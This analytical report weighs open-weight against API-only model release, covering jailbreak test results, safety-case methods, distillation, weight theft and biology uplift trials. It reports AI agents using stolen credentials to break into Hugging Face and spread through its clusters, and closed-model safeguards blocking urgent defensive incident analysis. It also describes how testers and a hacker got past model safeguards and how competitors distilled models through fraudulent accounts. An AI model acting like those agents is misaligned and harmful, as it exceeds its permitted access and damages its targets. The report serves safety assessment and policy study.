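The 500 expert combinations are stronger evidence for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than random tries are. The expert's tries succeeded 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, so resisting all 500 is much harder than resisting 500 random tries. The rule of three doesn't apply to the expert combinations, however, because they weren't chosen at random.

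FAR.AI treats its test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it lacks defences that other companies already use, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks the test leaves out.

### What expert testers have found

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, whether it searched at random or with expert guidance. But according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them, including in longer tasks where the model acted on its own. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Still, an assessor shouldn't rely on FAR.AI's result alone.

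OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's most robust so far, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Forkast, a news site, reports that AISI found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that may be more serious than those that led to Fable 5's suspension.

By late 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 leading AI systems over two years. It reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, so API-only release has not yet stopped a team this skilled from bypassing a model's safeguards. However, AISI's experts needed 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier.

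In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies gives the times behind this comparison. The earlier model took about ten minutes to break, because a public jailbreak already worked on it, and the later one took more than seven hours. The strongest protection covered only a narrow set of requests. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

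Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, and only a little to models becoming more intelligent. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a more capable model is harder to jailbreak, or that a company's safeguards against biological misuse also protect against hacking.

Seven hours is hard to translate into *b*. Davies calls time a rough measure. His colleagues do this work full-time, so a novice working alone might need weeks or never succeed. For a professional group, though, seven hours is a day's work, and the result might stay usable for months. The same safeguards could therefore give a *b* near zero for novices and near one for professionals. Automation may also reduce the need for experts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

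Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results on a single set of safeguards, its Constitutional Classifiers, which check requests and answers for help with weapons of mass destruction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to most of the test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a less strict version that raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and invited the public to attack it in February 2025. Within about a week, one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

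The 3,000 hours of testing were therefore evidence about a system Anthropic couldn't sell. An assessor who applied the results to the usable version would have overestimated its strength.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This is a considerable improvement because both results come from a system that Anthropic could deploy. However, Anthropic is still reporting on its own product, and the result is about chemical and biological weapons, whereas the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 in June 2026 was for hacking.

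DeepSeek's own API is at the weak end of the range. Struppek and colleagues bypassed its safeguards with a public jailbreak, so *b* is probably close to one among attackers who try to bypass them.

### From test results to a claim about risk

Even a precise measurement of how hard a model is to jailbreak doesn't show how much harm its safeguards prevent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that testers can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

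One way to make the connection is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a broad claim, such as that a hosted model adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, and divides it into smaller, testable claims.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for evaluating safeguards. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, then describes the safeguards it plans to use. It collects evidence that they work, preferably with help from outsiders, and plans regular retests. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and explains why. Writing down the requirements first makes it harder to choose an easy target after seeing the results.

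Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, show how a developer might test the safeguards on a hosted assistant. They consider novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and would spend at least two weeks on an attack. Experts write a set of harmful requests representing what such an attacker would need to ask. Paid testers then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets in a given time.

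Bans complicate this test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, but telling testers whenever the host would have banned them and adding a time penalty. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Testers can't try illegal methods, such as using a stolen identity, so experts have to estimate the effect of those. A developer can also test the speed of its patches separately.

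The developer then puts the results into a model of the attack:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success*

The average chance of success depends on how long attackers are willing to work. Safeguards lower it by making the same progress take longer:

*time needed with safeguards = time needed without them + time spent evading them*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices using a model without safeguards have a 5% chance of success after ten weeks. The tests suggest that evading the safeguards would add 15 weeks, so reaching the same 5% chance would take 25 weeks. If 40 in 100 attackers would persist for ten weeks but only ten would persist for 25 weeks, a quarter of those 40 would still get this much help despite the safeguards, so *b* is 0.25.

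The same calculation can help with a decision about open weights, although Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their case. With open weights, the ten-week figure applies to any attacker who can run the model. In the example, open release would therefore let up to 30 more attackers in every 100 get the full help. The assessor still has to allow for the substitute, as in the earlier formula.

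Safeguards can weaken after release, when many more people start looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep testing, to watch for jailbreaks on the internet and black markets, and to reduce the risk within a month if it is heading above the limit. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices needed time to carry out their attacks, so responding within a month was quick enough. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes only days.

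Clymer and colleagues say that the month is arbitrary, and their simulation uses example numbers. Their method has no data from real attackers, and several of its claims are supported only by expert judgement. It also assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They accept that some of their assumptions are false but think that developers can choose cautious values. If the values are too cautious, however, a company may keep getting false alarms and stop responding to them.

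The method works best when an attacker needs many answers over weeks or months, as a novice trying to make a biological weapon might. It works badly when a few answers are enough, or when there are so many ways to cause harm that no set of test requests can represent them. Both are true of much of hacking, so a safety case for an API's biology safeguards isn't evidence that the API is protected against misuse for ransomware.

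### A checklist for assessors

These questions cover most of what an assessor needs to know before giving an API's safeguards credit:

1. Which attackers and which kinds of harm did the test cover?
2. Did the testers attack the version that customers use, through every route by which customers can reach it?
3. How many hours did they spend, how skilled were they, and what did they gain by succeeding?
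4. How useful were the jailbroken answers, compared with those of the same model without safeguards?
5. How long did the host take to detect misuse, ban the user and patch the jailbreak, and how soon was the user back?
6. How many ordinary requests did the same version refuse?
7. If the testers found nothing, how many attempts did they make, how did they choose them, and how many successes could the grader have missed?
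8. When did the test take place, and what has changed since?

Google DeepMind suggests making up for testers' limited time by giving them full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the safeguards slightly. It also suggests keeping testers separate from the people who built the defences, so that the two groups don't overlook the same weakness.

An assessment is weak if it relies on how often the model refuses direct requests, or averages a well-protected field with a poorly protected one. A claim that nobody found a jailbreak is also a bad sign if it doesn't mention how hard anyone tried. Promises to ban or patch quickly deserve little credit until the company has shown how fast it responds in a drill or a real incident. If a company can't answer the questions about its own API, the assessor should calculate the marginal risk twice, with a high and a low value of *b*, and see whether the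 decision changes.

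## Other models attackers can use, and what defenders need

An attacker who can't get past one company's safeguards can try another company's model. A developer that has measured *b* for its own API still needs to know *s*, the uplift attackers can get elsewhere.

### How one weak API affects the rest

Suppose five companies host equally capable models, and each company's safeguards stop nine attackers in ten. An attacker can try all five. If success against one API is unrelated to success against another, 41% of attackers (1 − 0.9⁵) will get past at least one. The same skilled people would probably succeed everywhere, so the true share is between 10% and 41%. Now suppose one company neglects its safeguards and 80% of attackers get past them. At least 80% of attackers can then use an equally capable model, however much the other four companies spend on classifiers.

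The weak API also changes the estimate for a sixth company that is considering publishing an equally capable model. In the earlier illustrative numbers, the model raises attackers' chance of success by two percentage points more than older open models do, and nine in ten attackers can use the weights. If only 10% of attackers can already get that help through an API, publishing adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.6 points. If 80% can, it adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. The sixth company's release adds little risk by this measure because the weak API has already made attacks more likely to succeed.

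Real APIs differ about this much. FAR.AI spent an average of $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and found none for Claude Fable 5. But an API with weak safeguards is a substitute only if its model is capable enough for the attack.

Safeguards on the best-known APIs can be weak too. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Investigators at OALABS Research, who had a copy of his working files, found that he often gave the models vague instructions and left them to find the weaknesses and write the attack code. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he eventually got help with those requests as well.

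Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 running on his own machine, because ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model. Nobody has tested this directly, but CBS News reports that searching Hugging Face for one common name for open models without refusals returns more than 8,000 models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 is to jailbreak in June 2026. If Uren is right, even perfect safeguards on every API would now prevent little ordinary hacking.

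### How far open models trail closed ones

Some attacks do need a frontier model, and for those it matters how soon an open model will be as good. Researchers usually express this as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a certain score and an open model matching it. If a frontier developer keeps its model's weights private, attackers have to wait roughly that long for unrestricted help of the same quality.

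Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier, similar estimate.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. AISI gave two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, at levels from technical novice to expert, with five attempts at each task. It also let the models act on their own in simulated networks. One network requires a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

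Two newer estimates measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of Epoch AI's index for hacking, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of these measure how well a model constructs exploits. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

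| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
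| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The estimates all put the lag at months rather than years, but they show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking was 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025 and has since narrowed. Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range, but comes from different tests.

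The lag of any single model is also very uncertain. Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, between GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which also includes the score of GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6.

The choice of benchmark can affect whether an assessor concludes that attackers already have an equal substitute. A software engineer who writes as jyn points out that GLM-5.3 led all models on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, with 84.5% against 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 100%.

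Official tests also found a large gap on the harder work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3 jointly. The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the American models by a wide margin on ExploitBench, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

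A lower price can make up for some of the gap. In AISI's simulated networks, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore try about 70 times as often with DeepSeek, which helps when failed attempts have no penalty. In November, the testing company Vals gave models two simulated company networks to break into. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak reached about 81% of the objectives at $17 to $46 an attempt, while DeepSeek reached 73% at $2 to $3. The gap was wider in the harder network, where GPT-6 Sol Daybreak reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek reached 21.

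These lags are not forecasts, and AISI warns that its results don't show whether open models will soon repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, so a model might do much worse against a well-run company.

### What a few months buy

A lag is useful if defenders act during it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, benefited and fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

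Most software projects don't have Mozilla's staff. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, says Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects produced 1,587 confirmed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported an estimated 530 of them to the maintainers, who had patched only 75 by 22 May. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough.

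Users then have to install the fixes, which jyn thinks is the hardest part. A patched version of Linux doesn't help a power company that still runs a 2012 version of Windows, and some critical systems need a site visit or a carefully staged update. In the meantime, attackers can use a fix to find the flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. By October, the open model GLM-5.3 could do similar work. According to Epoch AI, it built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

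A few months can therefore help well-staffed software projects a lot, but hospitals and small utilities much less. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 delayed the weights by two weeks. That may be enough time to find many flaws, but judging by Glasswing's record, it isn't enough to fix most of them.

Public data make it hard to tell how well defenders have used the time. A study reported by Mediafax estimates that flaw disclosures by 13 large firms with access to Mythos Preview rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 more a month per firm on a base of 29. That estimate uses 267 Chinese technology firms without access for comparison, and it drops to about 40% when the comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic chose the firms that got access, so they may have been better prepared to begin with. Epoch AI adds that part of the general rise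 in serious disclosures during 2026 may come from more people looking for bugs.

The number of vulnerabilities disclosed also doesn't measure the damage done. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) looks back on "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerabilities disclosed late that month. He sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are trying to patch the internet. But the strain could also mean that defenders are falling behind, and the number of vulnerabilities doesn't show which explanation is right.

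In biology, a delay of a few months may help defenders very little. Dario Amodei gives the example of a pandemic virus made with the help of AI. He argues that developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated the Covid-19 vaccines. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could begin sooner, but many suppliers in many countries would have to adopt it. A six-month delay could still help if governments use it to start this work, but they would not finish in time.

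The lag between closed and open models can also provide a warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed models, which are about six months ahead, will show what the next open ones can do. It argues that society can wait to act on hacking because governments will respond after the first serious but survivable attacks. It considers biological attacks more worrying, but argues that most bioterrorists have been incompetent and that AI would probably double the effect of an attack before it multiplied it a thousandfold. The best objection, which the essay itself raises, is that bioterrorism is so rare that nobody may attempt it between those two stages. The warning would also come too late to stop the release of models already published.

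### Distillation

Distillation is a large part of why a hosted model's abilities spread beyond its developer. In distillation, a company sends a strong model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which exchanged more than 16 million messages with it. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's abilities in coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. Some requests had Claude grade answers so that the companies could use the grades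 in reinforcement learning.

Each account sent about 700 requests on average, which may not look unusual. Investigators saw the pattern when they compared accounts and found huge numbers of similar requests about the same narrow skills. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

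These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and favours stricter limits on selling chips to China. But OpenAI has made a similar complaint. According to Just Security, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Willison (2026) notes with some surprise in *Open letters about AI development* that the signatories of Microsoft's open letter defend distillation as a normal and widely used technique. Distillation raises *s* whether or not a particular case is legitimate.

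A company that distills a model gets its answers but not its weights, so it still needs a capable model of its own and a lot of computing power. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. Distillation also works best for skills that the stronger model readily demonstrates. A headline in The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so far behind on exploits. One plausible reason is that hosted models often refuse to write exploits, so there are fewer examples to copy. If so, API-side safeguards have some benefit even after a competitor has copied the model's general skills.

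According to Anthropic, models built this way probably won't keep the original model's safeguards, so a company that wants safeguards has to add its own. If it then publishes the weights, as all three of these companies often do, attackers can get some of the closed model's abilities without any of the controls around it.

Distillation through an API therefore shortens the time during which API release is safer than open release. Suppose open release would add 1.6 points over API release until an equally good open model comes out. If that takes seven months, the average difference over the first year is 1.6 × 7/12, or about 0.9 points. If distillation shortens that to four months, the average falls to about 0.5. An assessor who considered only the difference on release day would overestimate how much harm the API prevents.

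Distillation through the API makes the API baseline less safe than it looks, but it doesn't make open release safer. Competitors can also distil an open model, without being monitored or risking their accounts. Distillation most strengthens the case for limiting the model to use inside the company or by a few vetted customers, because competitors then have far fewer opportunities to collect its answers.

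### Stolen weights

Theft of a model's weights is rarer than distillation, but it gives the thief the whole model, including the ability to remove its refusals. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into its servers. It also defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. An assessor can ask a developer which level it meets and which attackers that level is not meant to stop.

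LLaMA and an early Mistral model leaked without a break-in, because both developers had given copies to outsiders. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers avoids that weakness but has to withstand hackers, who now have AI to help them. OpenAI acknowledges that in July 2026 its agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face. Over a weekend, they collected more credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. The agents weren't after a closed model's weights, but a company that hosts one could face a similar intruder.

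The effect of a theft on marginal risk depends on what the thief does with the weights. A government would probably keep them secret, so only that government would benefit. If the thief publishes them, the API release becomes an open one, without the testing that might have come before a planned open release. An assessor can include the probability of this in the comparison. For example, a one in ten chance that someone will steal and publish the weights soon after release reduces the expected difference between open and API release by a tenth, from 1.6 points to about 1.4. This correction is modest unless the developer's security is poor, and few outsiders know enough about any company's security to estimate the probability well.

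### What Hugging Face needed

When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, find the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards on the closed models it tried first blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

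Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face recommends that other organisations choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. It adds that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

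This case is strong evidence that safeguards on closed models can block urgent defensive work, and that an open model can do that work instead. It is weaker evidence about defenders in general, because Hugging Face has expert staff, plenty of computing power, and a business that depends on open models. A hospital would probably need an outside company to do the same work. The open model Hugging Face used was also several months behind the frontier in hacking, so the case doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the newest models on the day they come out.

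### Does openness favour attack or defence?

The companies that signed the open letter argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models "so they can detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats", according to CBS News. Open models also let many people look for flaws and fix them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Some security companies quickly saw uses for GLM-5.2. Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for nearly frontier-level security work, according to Axios.

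The argument works best for software, where one person can find a flaw and every user can install the fix, but it assumes that they do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Anthropic published his reply to the letter, and his main example is a pandemic virus, which he thinks an attacker might make with widely available materials. Amodei could be right about viruses and the signatories about hacking, but applying either conclusion to the other field would require more evidence. The pre-release tests Amodei wants can show what a model would do for an attacker, but not how quickly hospitals would patch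 their systems or governments would produce a vaccine.

The baseline also affects the benefits of openness, because help that defenders could get from a hosted model doesn't count as a benefit of open release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 100 succeed, or 120 if they have the new model. Defenders who have the model prevent a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against them. Half of the targets would use the model this way if its weights were open, but only one in ten would get vetted access from the developer if they weren't. The table shows how many attacks succeed if the developer's safeguards stop every attacker, and if a competitor's poorly safeguarded API already gives attackers equivalent help.

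| | No careless API | Careless API elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 100 | 120 |
| Vetted access only | 98 | 117 |
| Open weights | 105 | 105 |

If attackers can use the careless API, open release is clearly better than vetted access, because it gives attackers nothing new and gives law-abiding defenders a model they wouldn't have obtained by tricking someone's safeguards. Without that API, vetted access is the best option, although it reaches far fewer defenders. If the substitute is another open model, both sides already have it, so the new release changes little for either. The argument that openness helps defence is therefore strongest when attackers have good substitutes that defenders can't use.

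Real figures for such a table would do much to settle the dispute over hacking. Investigators would have to establish which models attackers used, which can be hard: when Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, it didn't know whether the agents ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an open one. Researchers could also compare how long fixes take to reach users with how long attackers take to exploit the flaws, before and after a major open release. If most users install fixes before attackers exploit the flaws, openness probably favours defence. To test how much each kind of model helps defenders, researchers could give several teams the same records of an attack and a different kind of model each: an ordinary API, an API limited to vetted users, or open weights.

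### Can vetted access replace open weights?

Vetted access gives defenders the best model available for finding and exploiting flaws, which so far has not been an open model. This access has also been growing. Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces that Mythos 5 is now part of the company's Claude Security product. It also announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and plans to expand the programme that verifies security professionals. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model to selected customers.

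Such a programme could have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals if the company had joined before the attack and its approval covered the work. An intrusion that spreads over a weekend leaves no time to apply. The host would also have to relax its filters for real attack code, or its classifiers could still block the company's requests.

Other needs are harder for a host to meet. Hugging Face would have had to send stolen credentials and attack data to another company. A host can promise not to keep the data, but some organisations aren't allowed to send it at all. Access can also end without warning, as it did in June when the US government's order cut off organisations using Mythos 5. The host also decides who qualifies. Chinese firms can't join Glasswing, though they run widely used software, and a small town's IT department might never apply.

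Self-hosting excludes people too. GLM-5.2 needs more hardware than most small organisations own, and they may find a hosted model with proper vetting much easier to use. But GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, now runs on equipment that costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000, according to jyn. This lower hardware requirement also raises *o*, the share of attackers who can run the model.

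For now, defenders seem best served by having both vetted access to frontier models, for finding flaws early, and an open model on their own servers, for emergencies and confidential data. Several good open models already exist, so meeting the second need doesn't require developers to release the weights of each new frontier model immediately. A developer who cites the Hugging Face case in favour of a release should therefore show what its model would let defenders do that they can't do with GLM-5.3 or K3.

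## Worked comparisons for biology, hacking and intimate images

Developers rarely have measured values for the quantities in the formula, but rough values can show which one is most worth measuring. The tables below compare publishing a model's weights with offering the same model only through an API, so the result is always (*o* − *b*)(*u* − *s*). Each table gives low, middle and high values for *o*, *b* and *u* − *s*, the model's advantage over the best substitute. The last two columns show the result when one input takes its low or high value and the others keep their middle values.

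### Biology: the trial with novices

The best evidence on *u* in biology comes from a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could search the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had their safety classifiers turned off, so the trial comes close to measuring uplift without safeguards.

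The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

This difference is far too small to show that the models did harm, and the trial was too small to show that they didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Successes were rarer than that, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to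 the 6.6% who succeeded without models, that gives 8.7%, with a range from 4.6% to 15.5%. The uplift over the internet alone could therefore be anywhere from minus two to plus nine percentage points.

One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the participants' transcripts contain frequent errors, such as the wrong DNA fragments or assembly method, and that 2026 models are more accurate. If bad advice was the main problem, the trial understates what a novice could do with a 2026 model.

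Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, which also produced the transcript analysis jointly with RAND. But correct advice doesn't show that the person receiving it could complete the experiment, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

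Novices gained much more from language models when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a trial with novices leaves out the people for whom *u* is highest.

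The same experiment offers some evidence on *b*. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could have dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. But they were answering test questions, many of which a host might reasonably allow, and companies have since strengthened their biology classifiers.

### From laboratory skill to the risk of an outbreak

The trial measured laboratory skill, but the formula requires a probability of harm. Parry, Williams and colleagues connect the two in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* They surveyed 77 people, some of them experts in biosecurity or virology and the rest forecasters with good records. They asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

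The respondents then imagined that someone had repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for such an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with models completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. After learning the real results, the respondents expected a success rate of 7% in a 2026 repeat. Linear interpolation between the first two forecasts gives a risk of 0.34% for that result, an increase of four in 10,000.

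In the table, *u* − *s* is how much the risk of an outbreak would rise if everyone who might cause one had the new model instead of the best substitute. All risks are in chances per 10,000 per year.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis | Result at low | Result at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *o* | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Assumed | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| *b* | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Assumed | 2.7 | 0.4 |
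| *u* − *s* | 0 | 4 | 40 | Low: assumed, in line with the trial. Middle: interpolated from forecasts. High: forecast if 25% succeed | 0 | 20 |

Using the middle value for every input, open release adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 chances in 10,000 of an outbreak each year. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, that would be 20 expected deaths a year. Varying the advantage over the substitute changes this estimate by far the most, from zero to 200 deaths a year.

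The forecasts are weak evidence for this comparison. In the first survey, a quarter of the respondents put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The survey also had no question about who would have access to the models. If the respondents assumed that safeguards would stop some attackers, the table understates how much risk unrestricted access would add.

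Experts have also overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with models to succeed. But experts underestimated how fast the models would improve on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most experts thought no model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The high value in the table is therefore a serious possibility.

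The experts in that study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 0.4% if governments and companies also introduced closed weights, protection against jailbreaks, and compulsory screening of customers and orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The study doesn't report how much of this 0.85-percentage-point reduction comes from closed weights. If DNA screening accounts for most of it, that protection would extend to misuse of open models too.

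### Why small differences in *b* matter for biology

Anthropic treats biological risk as a special case because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made the materials easier to get. The size of the possible harm also changes how precisely an assessor needs to know *b*.

If the new model's advantage is at the high value, 40 in 10,000, raising *b* from 0.02 to 0.03 adds 0.4 in 10,000 to the yearly risk from the API version. That is four more expected deaths a year if an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, and 400 if it would kill ten million. No existing test could detect this change in the safeguards. To tell a *b* of 0.02 from one of 0.03 reliably, a company would need nearly 4,000 realistic attackers testing each version. Active Site's trial, the largest of its kind, had 153 participants.

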